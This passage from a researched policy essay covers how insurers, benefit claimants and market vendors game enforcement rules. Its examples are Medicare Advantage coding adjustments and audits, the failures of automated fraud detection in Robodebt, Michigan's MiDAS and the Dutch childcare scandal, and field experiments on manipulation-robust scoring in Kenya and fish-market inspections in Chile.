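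MedPAC compares people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes), and takes account of whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding, on the assumption that the two groups are equally sick on average. By this method, private plans' scores were 17% higher in 2023 and will be about 10% higher in 2026. The government cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9%, so in 2026 they will still be about 4% too high, which will cost it $22 billion. The estimates can change with new data. MedPAC first projected a 16% difference for 2025 and later reduced it to 12%, partly because coding had grown more slowly than it expected.

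Insurers dispute these figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites a CMS staff analysis that puts the difference at only 1.5–2%. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that this is the difference that would have remained in 2022, after that year's 5.9% cut, if today's formula had already applied. Because coding intensity usually grows over time, KFF considers the figure consistent with MedPAC's 4% for 2026.

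AHIP, the insurers' trade body, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rejected MedPAC's estimates by keeping to the legal minimum cut when it could have made a larger one. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since 2014. CMS staff also found that, under the formula used in 2022, scores were still 10% too high after the cut, the same as MedPAC's estimate for that year.

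### A flat cut to every score

The following example shows how a flat cut affects three insurers with identical members. If the insurers coded like doctors in traditional Medicare, the government would pay $10,000 for each member before any cut.

| Insurer's coding | Payment without a cut | With a 5.9% cut | With a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional Medicare | $10,000 | $9,410 | $9,070 |
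| 10% higher | $11,000 | $10,351 | $9,977 |
| 20% higher | $12,000 | $11,292 | $10,884 |

MedPAC estimates that a 9.3% cut would cancel the average effect of coding in 2026. In the example, that cut would take $930 per member from the insurer that added nothing and still overpay the heaviest coder by $884. Raising the cutoff on a test because some people cheat hurts those who don't in the same way. In 2024, insurers that together covered 16% of private-plan members coded too little to offset the existing cut, so they lost money from it, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

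The cut also does little to discourage insurers from adding codes. KFF describes an insurer with a base rate of $12,000 that adds a code for morbid obesity, which raises the risk score by 0.186. After CMS's routine adjustment for the general rise in scores, the code would bring in about $2,092 a year without the flat cut and $1,968 with it.

MedPAC has suggested sorting insurers into high, medium and low coding groups and cutting payments by a different amount for each group. This would be fairer to insurers that code modestly, as long as insurers landed in the high group because they code heavily and not because their members are sicker.

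### Removing codes from the formula

CMS can instead stop paying for the codes that are easiest to inflate. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a formula called V28, which removed or limited diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare. V28 narrowed the category for vascular disease, the added diagnosis in MedPAC's example. Under V28, CMS also pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers no longer gain by recording complications. MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores in 2024 would have been 18% higher than traditional Medicare's under the old formula and 9% higher under V28.

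But the removed codes also described real illness. An insurer now receives no more for members with severe diabetes than for those with mild diabetes, which gives it a reason to avoid the people the risk score was meant to protect.

V28 mostly affected the right insurers. Among those more than 25% above traditional Medicare under the old formula, the difference fell by 23 percentage points on average, while those below traditional Medicare lost almost nothing. But insurers only 0–5% above it lost 7.9 points, more than those 5–15% above it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that several MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that also penalises smaller or more compliant insurers. KFF cites an analysis of V28's first two years, which found that insurers passed on 17–24% of the expected payment cuts to members through reduced benefits or higher charges.

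From 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a particular visit, except for people who have switched insurers. KFF found that unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of those added by chart reviews in 2022, and insurers could put more effort into linking diagnoses to visits. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* notes that this work has a cost, and that a larger flat cut could reduce the effect of coding without that cost. The full letter (Brookings, 2026) warns that if insurers recover most of the excluded diagnoses, the flat cut would have to rise further.

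CMS has not taken that course. It kept the cut at 5.9% and dropped a further update to the formula, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* (Becker's). CMS had received nearly 47,000 comments on its January proposal, which would have raised payments by 0.09%. The final increase is 2.48%, or 4.98% including expected growth in risk scores (CMS, 2026).

### Audits of medical records

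An auditor can read the medical record behind a code and reclaim the payment if the record does not support the code. Auditing is the only one of the three responses that looks at individual codes, so in principle it can spare accurate coders. But it cannot recover the extra payments that result from thorough, accurate coding, because the records support those codes. It also requires honest insurers to collect records from many doctors, and it counts a patient's real disease as an error if the doctor documented it badly.

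For years the audits recovered little, because CMS reclaimed only the overpayments for the members it had sampled. It collected $13.7 million from audits of 37 contracts for 2007. Suppose auditors check 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $300. The insurer owes $60,000 if it repays only for those 200, but $15 million if CMS applies the average to all 50,000. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate from its samples in this way for payments from 2018 onwards.

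Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued over CMS's decision not to make a correction that the agency had once promised for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. If some of the diagnosis codes in those records are false, patients with a given code cost less on average than patients who truly have the disease, so the formula may pay too little for a true case. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its reasons without giving insurers a proper chance to respond. CMS has appealed.

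The agency also plans to audit far more insurers. It previously audited about 5% of contracts a year, but it selected 355 contracts for its audit of 2019 payments. On 16 November 2026 it proposed changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027. EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026) reports that Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's fell 10% two days after the proposal.

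The health department's inspector general conducts separate audits. Two of them, released in September, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*.

### Ranking insurers by how much they game

Auditors could use their time better if they knew which insurers exaggerated most. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to rank them. They extend the model of strategic classification by giving each insurer its own reluctance to game, λ. In a simple version, with rewards that rise in proportion to the share of members given a diagnosis and costs that rise with the square of the exaggeration, an insurer reports

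true rate + 1/(2λ).

Suppose insurer A has λ = 10 and 5% of its members have a disease, but it reports 10%. Insurer B has λ = 30 and sicker members, 12% of whom have the disease, and it reports about 14%. A exaggerates by 5 percentage points and B by less than 2, but an auditor who looked only at reported rates would pick B.

Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate λ from an insurer's reports without knowing its members' true health. But an auditor can still rank insurers by comparing what each would have reported for the same patients. In the example, A would have reported 17% for B's members. The method borrows from medical research and treats each insurer as a "treatment" that patients receive. A model estimates how often each insurer would record a diagnosis for patients with given characteristics. The auditor then compares two insurers' predicted rates for the same patients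 and ranks the one with the higher rate as gaming more.

This works only under strong assumptions. Insurers must face the same rewards and the same kind of costs, and must never report too few diagnoses. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being enrolled with any insurer. The data must be accurate and include every difference in health that affects both which insurer people have and whether they receive the diagnosis. Any difference that remains must come from gaming.

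The researchers tested the method on simulated data designed to meet its main statistical assumptions. With 20 parties whose patients differed considerably from one party to another, auditing the seven that the method ranked worst caught on average 86% of the five heaviest gamers. A standard method that looks for unusual cases caught 52%. When patients did not differ between parties, the new method had no advantage.

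The case study ranked US states rather than insurers, because data on private claims are not widely available. Chang and colleagues used the traditional Medicare claims of 37,893 people to compare how often patients in each state were diagnosed with uncomplicated diabetes. States that ranked as heavier gamers tended to have more for-profit health providers, which some researchers suspect of inflating diagnoses. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and most were not statistically significant. The researchers compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, so about five correlations would be expected to be significant by chance if the statistics were independent. The study provides little evidence that the method finds real gaming.

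The method could also make an honest insurer look guilty. Suppose an insurer runs good diabetes clinics, which attract people who have symptoms but no diagnosis yet. The data include their ages and past diagnoses, but not their symptoms. If 15% of them turn out to have diabetes, compared with 10% of apparently similar people elsewhere, the method counts the extra five percentage points as gaming. It would do the same if an insurer found more cases by testing its members more carefully.

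Past diagnoses can also mislead in the other direction. If an insurer has exaggerated its members' illnesses for years, they already look sick in the data, and a new false code seems normal. To use the method on private plans, auditors would need a measure of health that insurers do not control, such as laboratory results.

Chang and colleagues recommend first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results. During that period, a wrong ranking would not harm an honest insurer. If auditors later used the ranking to choose whom to examine, the insurer could still defend itself with its medical records, but it could not do so if CMS used the ranking to set payments.

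## Benefit fraud systems that accused innocent people

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to find people who had claimed too much in benefits, and all three accused many thousands of people who had not cheated. A person on benefits may have only a few old payslips to answer such an accusation, whereas an insurer that Medicare accuses of exaggerating can reply with medical records and lawyers.

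### A year's income spread evenly

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for each fortnight depends by law on what they earned in it. The tax office records the total that each employer paid them over a year or a period of employment. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court ruling, describes the scheme Australians called Robodebt, in which the Department of Human Services used tax records to check reported earnings between July 2015 and November 2019. Software spread the income on the tax record evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not explain a difference.

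Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. If the tax record does not show when the job ended, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns an income of A$1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850, although the person received the right amount.

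Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same invented rules, someone who claims all year and conceals A$2,600 earned in a single fortnight should lose that fortnight's A$600 benefit. Averaged over the year, the concealed income is only A$100 a fortnight, so the software detects no overpayment.

Averaging works if people earn the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. According to a summary in Austaxpolicy, an expert witness analysed government data on recipients with earnings and found that fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The share was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and no more than 10% for parenting payments.

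The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had under-reported their earnings, and when the department recalculated their debts from payslips, they owed at least as much as they had paid. An early pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to passages of the later royal commission's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

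### Why Robodebt lasted four years

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the method of calculating overpayments would not change.

By the end of 2016 people were complaining in large numbers, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, criticised the department's letters and service but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Officials had misled the inquiry about the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the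 other by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but the department kept using it. In 2019 Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, much like the person in the example. The government admitted that her debt was unlawful, and the Solicitor-General's advice that September led to the end of the scheme.

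The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised refunds. Under a settlement described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it also paid A$112 million, including legal costs. Evidence of what officials had known came out later, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring more. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

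### Fraud findings without a human in Michigan

Michigan's system went further than Robodebt by deciding whether people had committed fraud as well as calculating debts. The state introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for unemployment claims in October 2013. When it found a conflict between a claim and other records, such as an employer's report, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant gave an unsatisfactory answer or none, it could issue a finding of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which MiDAS inferred from mismatched records and unanswered mail. Penalties could reach four times the benefits in question.

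MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reports that the state acknowledged the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while it ran without human backup. Some of those people faced criminal charges.

Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, a reversal rate of almost half suggests that these findings were unreliable.

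Appeals and reports by the state's auditor general exposed the errors. Judges hearing the appeals often pointed to problems with the data. The agency began requiring staff to check fraud findings before issuing them. The state agreed to broader reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022. It later awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

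### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits and used a risk model to help choose which claims to examine. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document the last €100 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000.

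The authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Associated Press reported from the inquiry's findings that an innocent administrative error could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The model's errors are hard to separate from the officials' errors, because the model helped choose whom to check and officials then applied a rule that turned small mistakes into large debts.

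A second inquiry, described in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how this happened and warned that it could happen again unless officials changed how they treated people's constitutional rights.

The Dutch government paid victims at least €30,000 each in compensation, but it had trouble identifying them. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites reporting by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. If that is correct, the remedy made the opposite mistake from the original system. A generous fixed payment with light checks reaches real victims faster, but it also reaches other people.

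### Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

Even an accurate system will mostly accuse honest people if fraud is rare enough. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent. A system that catches 95% of fraud will correctly flag 9,500 of those 10,000 claims. If it also flags 5% of the 990,000 honest claims, it will wrongly flag 49,500, so about 84% of its flags will be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is, as the following table shows for the same system and a million claims.

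| Fraudulent claims | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 32% |

An agency that checks only its most suspicious cases is in the lower rows of the table, and it moves to a higher row if it extends the same check to everyone. The Australian department did something similar. Before 2015, its data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked riskiest. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. It assumed that years of unexamined discrepancies must contain a lot of unpaid debt, but the royal commission thought the earlier investigations had probably already found most of the overpayments.

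Human review helps but may not be enough. Suppose reviewers examine all 59,000 flags in the first row, clear 90% of the honest people and correctly uphold 90% of the fraud cases. They would accuse 8,550 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so more than a third of the people they accuse would be innocent. Reviewers who tend to trust the computer would wrongly accuse even more.

### How wrong flags became debts

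A wrong flag may do little harm if an official investigates it and drops it, but Robodebt made the claimant disprove it. Staff had previously used legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department left this to claimants, who had no such powers. Reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, although the tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

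Glenn describes a woman, "Ms H", who left a job in November 2010 but whose tax record showed her working there all year. The business had since changed owners several times, and she could not get payslips from it. A debt collector demanded A$5,874.53 from her. Another claimant, a casual security guard, confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct. He did not know that the system would average it, and his honest answer produced a debt of A$3,777.43. The department eventually reduced both debts to zero. American shopkeepers who answered agents' questions about small deposits similarly provided the evidence for seizing their lawful money.

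The department also imposed penalties before anyone had looked at the case. Software added a 10% fee if a claimant did not reply, which in the worked example would raise the debt to A$6,435. The law exempted people with a reasonable excuse, but the first letters did not mention this. The department could deduct debts from current benefits, and it used automatically generated notices to take former claimants' tax refunds.

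The right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know about the accusation or can't understand it. In Australia, some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and early letters omitted the phone number of the team handling the reviews. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time. Dutch parents who got to court often lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until 2019. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the first inquiry found judges had played a part in the scandal.

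Officials also had reasons not to look for errors. The royal commission found that Australian managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A false debt that nobody contested counted as a success by that measure. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, fines from fraud cases made up most of a Michigan fund that grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. The agency's finances did not suffer when it accused the wrong person, though this does not prove that anyone ignored errors for the money.

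The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and to publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It said officials should not collect a debt under dispute unless the law expressly allowed it. It also recommended publishing first-level tribunal rulings and setting up a system to alert senior officials to important ones, because otherwise a successful appeal helps only the person who made it.

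Publishing an enforcement rule can help people game it, but publishing Robodebt's would have carried little risk because claimants couldn't easily change what employers had told the tax office years earlier. Publishing the rule would have let people know that the software was averaging their income, which many learned only after receiving a debt.

### Losses from weak checks

Michigan also shows what can happen when checks are too weak. Unemployment claims overwhelmed the state early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and it paid out $39 billion to 3.5 million residents. Deloitte estimated that up to $8.5 billion went to fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press, which also cites reports of more than $20 billion in fraudulent payments in California. Bridge Michigan reports that a Michigan state audit found at least $3.9 billion in improper payments. Improper payments differ from fraudulent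 ones because they can include money paid to people who applied honestly but did not qualify.

Staff could not have examined millions of urgent claims by hand, so some automated checking was necessary. MiDAS was built to find fraud, but it had not prepared the state for these claims. The state's incentives had also changed. It had kept the fines under MiDAS, but the federal government funded 97% of the money that Michigan later paid to fraudsters, so the state bore little of the loss.

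Data matching also finds real overpayments. About 202,000 people in the Australian class action received nothing from the 2021 settlement because their debts were based on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence rather than income averaging. Glenn thought the department could reasonably ask people to explain a discrepancy. Robodebt's main fault was that it treated the discrepancy as proof of a debt when the person didn't answer or couldn't find the records.

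The timing of a check also affects how much harm a mistake does. If an agency checks a claim before paying, a mistake delays money that the claimant may badly need, but it does not create a debt. If the agency checks years later, the claimant has spent the money and may have lost the records. A quick check of identity and employment before payment can do less harm than a large recovery programme afterwards, if staff resolve doubtful cases quickly.

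### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the Dutch childcare system. Its model, Smart Check, flagged applications for social assistance that might need investigation. According to the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points, was trained on past cases, and passed each flagged application to an employee. A wrong flag would therefore lead to an unnecessary investigation instead of an automatic debt.

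The city tested the model for bias before using it, found some, and revised it. It then ran a pilot on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found the model neither fair nor effective enough.

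A model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones. Suppose developers adjust a model until it wrongly flags 10% of honest men and 10% of honest women in past files. If the model treats irregular income as a warning sign, and more of the honest women who apply the following year have irregular incomes, it will wrongly flag a higher percentage of women than men. The old files may also make the model's fraud predictions less accurate, because they record the fraud that officials found, which depends on whom they investigated.

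Smart Check was one model in one city, so it is weak evidence that no fair model is possible. But the pilot served its purpose, because it exposed the problems while each flag still went to an employee, and the city stopped before extending the system. The Australian department's pilot also had alarming results, but the department expanded Robodebt anyway.

### Britain's new checks on bank accounts

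Britain has since given its welfare department wider powers. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the department can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the conditions for them. One condition is the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department can also recover debts directly from the bank accounts of people who no longer receive benefits and refuse to repay.

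Bank balances are a more reliable measure of savings than averaged wages are of fortnightly income, but they are still a proxy. Benefit rules ignore some kinds of money, including certain compensation payments, and a bank may not know where a deposit came from. If banks checked the accounts of five million people and wrongly matched 1% of them, the department would have 50,000 honest claimants to clear. To avoid repeating Robodebt, its staff would have to find out whose money it was and whether it counted towards the limit before stopping anyone's benefit.

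## Field experiments in Kenya and Chile on enforcement that expects gaming

Amsterdam tried its fraud model on real applications and dropped it when the results were poor. In Kenya and Chile, researchers went further and randomly assigned different scoring rules or inspection schedules to compare how much people gamed each one.

### Scoring phone users in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya score loan applicants on how they use their phones, and some applicants have learned to exploit this. One man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a scoring rule designed on the assumption that people will game it. The paper extends Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification by measuring how hard it is for real people to fake their behaviour.

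The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app estimated a characteristic, such as income or intelligence, and paid people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week based on its estimate.

The researchers built their rule in three steps:

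1. In some weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. The researchers used these weeks to estimate each person's natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour for a given reward, the cheaper it was to fake.
3. A program then searched for the weights that would predict best *after* people had responded to them.

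The model assumes that each further fake call or text costs more than the last. Faking n of them costs ½cn², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to fake. A person who earns w for each one stops when the next would cost as much as it earns, at

n = w/c.

The estimated c for making a call was about 14 times that for sending a text. Receiving a call was harder to fake than making one, because someone else has to place the call.

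### Why cheap features get less weight

Faking makes scores less accurate when some people are better at it than others, because a score then partly measures skill at faking. If everyone were equally good at faking, the enforcer could allow for it, for example by raising the cutoff on a test. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it about twice as easy to fake as people at the 10th.

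Suppose a lender scores applicants on texts and calls. For an ordinary applicant, c is 0.2 for texts and 2 for calls. Both values are half as large for a skilled applicant. When nobody fakes, texts predict repayment better than calls do, so a standard rule gives 2 points for each text and 1 for each call. Under this rule, the ordinary applicant fakes 10 texts and, on average, half a call, while the skilled applicant fakes 20 texts and one call. An adjusted rule gives 1 point for each text and 2 for each call.

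| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Points an ordinary applicant gains by faking | 20.5 | 7 |
| Points a skilled applicant gains by faking | 41 | 14 |
| Skilled applicant's unearned advantage | 20.5 | 7 |

The adjusted rule would predict less well if everyone were honest, but it gives skilled fakers a much smaller advantage.

In the real experiment, the standard rule for guessing income deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, because richer participants sent fewer. Given the estimated cost of changing texting habits, an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response. The adjusted rule deducted about 0.1 cents per text, which would lead to about three fewer texts a week, plus a similar amount for each evening text. It kept most of the weight on calls.

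Many companies instead wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it on the new data. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to make gaming matter, retraining never produced a stable rule. The retrained rule gave little weight to the behaviour people had been faking, so they stopped faking it, and the next version gave it more weight again.

### Results with the formula hidden and revealed

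In the last part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or the adjusted rule and either hid or revealed the formula. The table shows the typical error in a week's payment, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, revealing it raised the error by 23% (plus or minus about 12 percentage points), while switching to the adjusted rule and revealing that raised it by 9% (plus or minus about 8). An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), reported increases of 17% and 6%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

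Both rules predicted income poorly. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment is good evidence that the adjusted rule is less affected by gaming, but it does not show that a lender should rely on either rule.

The researchers' model also overestimated the harm from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when it was revealed, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted rule was close. An enforcer that relied on such a model without running a trial might give up useful features to prevent gaming that would never happen.

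### People who misread the rule

When the formula was hidden, participants often guessed wrong. About 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, compared with 26% when the formula was revealed. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the participants resemble the film narrators who disguised words their platform may never have restricted.

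People can also misread a rule they have seen. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The mistake grew when a rule had more features or more unequal weights.

Suppose an applicant scores 50 on each of two features and needs a weighted average of 60. The first feature carries 80% of the weight and the second 20%, but each point on the first takes twice as much effort. Adding 12.5 points to the first feature brings the average to 60. An applicant who believes the weights are 60% and 40% will think that effort on the second feature raises the average more. The same effort adds 25 points there, but the true average rises only to 55.

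Other applicants may give up because they wrongly think they cannot pass, or work to reach a cutoff they have already cleared. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can also hurt the enforcer. If qualified people fall short while unqualified people overshoot and pass, the enforcer would do better with applicants who understood the rule perfectly, even though such applicants would also be better at gaming it.

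Publishing a formula is not enough to make it clear. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that people in focus groups struggled with decimals. The app therefore offered "3 shillings per 10 texts" instead of 0.3 shillings per text, and participants could move sliders to see what different numbers of calls and texts would earn them. The researchers also limited each rule to three features. A lender that uses hundreds would find it much harder to make its rule clear.

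### Inspecting fish stalls in Chile

Chile bans the catch and sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish breed. Small boats catch most of the hake at night along a long coast, so the fisheries agency, Sernapesca, found it easier to inspect the street markets that sell it. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested different ways of inspecting these markets with the agency during the 2015 ban.

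Vendors travel in groups, called circuits, between markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. The researchers separately varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Sernapesca also sent letters, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up posters in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, asking people not to buy hake in September.

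Inspectors' records missed whatever vendors hid, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers, mostly middle-aged women who looked like typical customers, to ask for hake even where none was on display. The researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors sold it.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign. When hidden and "frozen" fish were included, the reduction was 13 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

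### How vendors learned to avoid fines

Some vendors hid hake in coolers behind their price boards. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake during the ban was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or called it frozen.

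Vendors learn from each inspection how likely another visit is and where inspectors look. Suppose a day's hake brings in $30, the fine is $200, and a vendor expects an inspection one day in five. Selling openly carries an expected fine of $40, so the vendor would lose money. But if hiding the fish costs $10 in lost sales and fools inspectors three times in four, the expected fine drops to $10 and the vendor makes $10. If inspectors start coming three days in ten, the vendor still makes $5.

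This may explain why twice-weekly inspections did worse than weekly ones. Both had similar effects early in the month, but by the end, vendors inspected twice a week were selling more hake. The results below count all hake, whether open, hidden or "frozen". The inspection rows overlap because each inspected circuit had both a schedule type and a frequency.

| Method | Extra reduction in stalls selling hake | Cost per hake saved |
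|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 6 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19 points | $4.51 |
| Inspections twice a week | 7 points | $17.79 |
| Inspections once a week | 16 points | $4.13 |
| Information campaign | 13 points | $4.98 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is statistically significant, but the difference between once and twice a week could be due to chance. The costs per fish are equally uncertain, since Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak calculated them from the same estimates. Sales fell by 36 points in markets with neither inspections nor the campaign, so the reductions in the table are in addition to a larger fall that the experiment does not explain.

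Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca more because it had to keep staff available, but they prevented enough extra sales to justify the added cost. Under a predictable schedule, vendors could sell on the other days. They appear to have done so, because the same vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker because Sernapesca chose which markets in a circuit to inspect.

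Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model can explain both the success of unpredictable visits in Chile and Italy's experience of publishing its audit thresholds, which seem to conflict. As in Lazear's example of police watching roads, unpredictability works better only if there are enough inspectors to deter people everywhere. Chile's fine was much larger than the profit from the fish, so fewer visits were enough to deter vendors.

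In markets that had only the information campaign, mystery shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake, because vendors had no reason to hide it from customers. The government expanded the campaign the following year and ran similar ones for three other species. This approach depends on customers who care about the rule's purpose, so it would do less against tax evasion, where a customer who pays a plumber in cash may share the gain.

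### Higher stakes, longer periods and unknown costs

Weekly payments in Kenya averaged less than $4, similar to a typical digital loan there at the time. People's responses rose roughly in proportion to the reward, but only over this small range. An American health insurer can gain thousands of dollars from one diagnosis code, so it can afford methods that no participant would have considered.

Both experiments were also short. Each Kenyan rule lasted a week, and the Chilean ban lasted a month. People may find better ways to cheat over several years, though the researchers in Kenya tried to allow for this. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, reports that they held focus groups to find the most effective ways of faking each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant. In Chile, a longer trial might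 have reversed the result on frequency. The researchers' simulations predict that frequent inspections work better once vendors in both groups have learned all they can about hiding fish.

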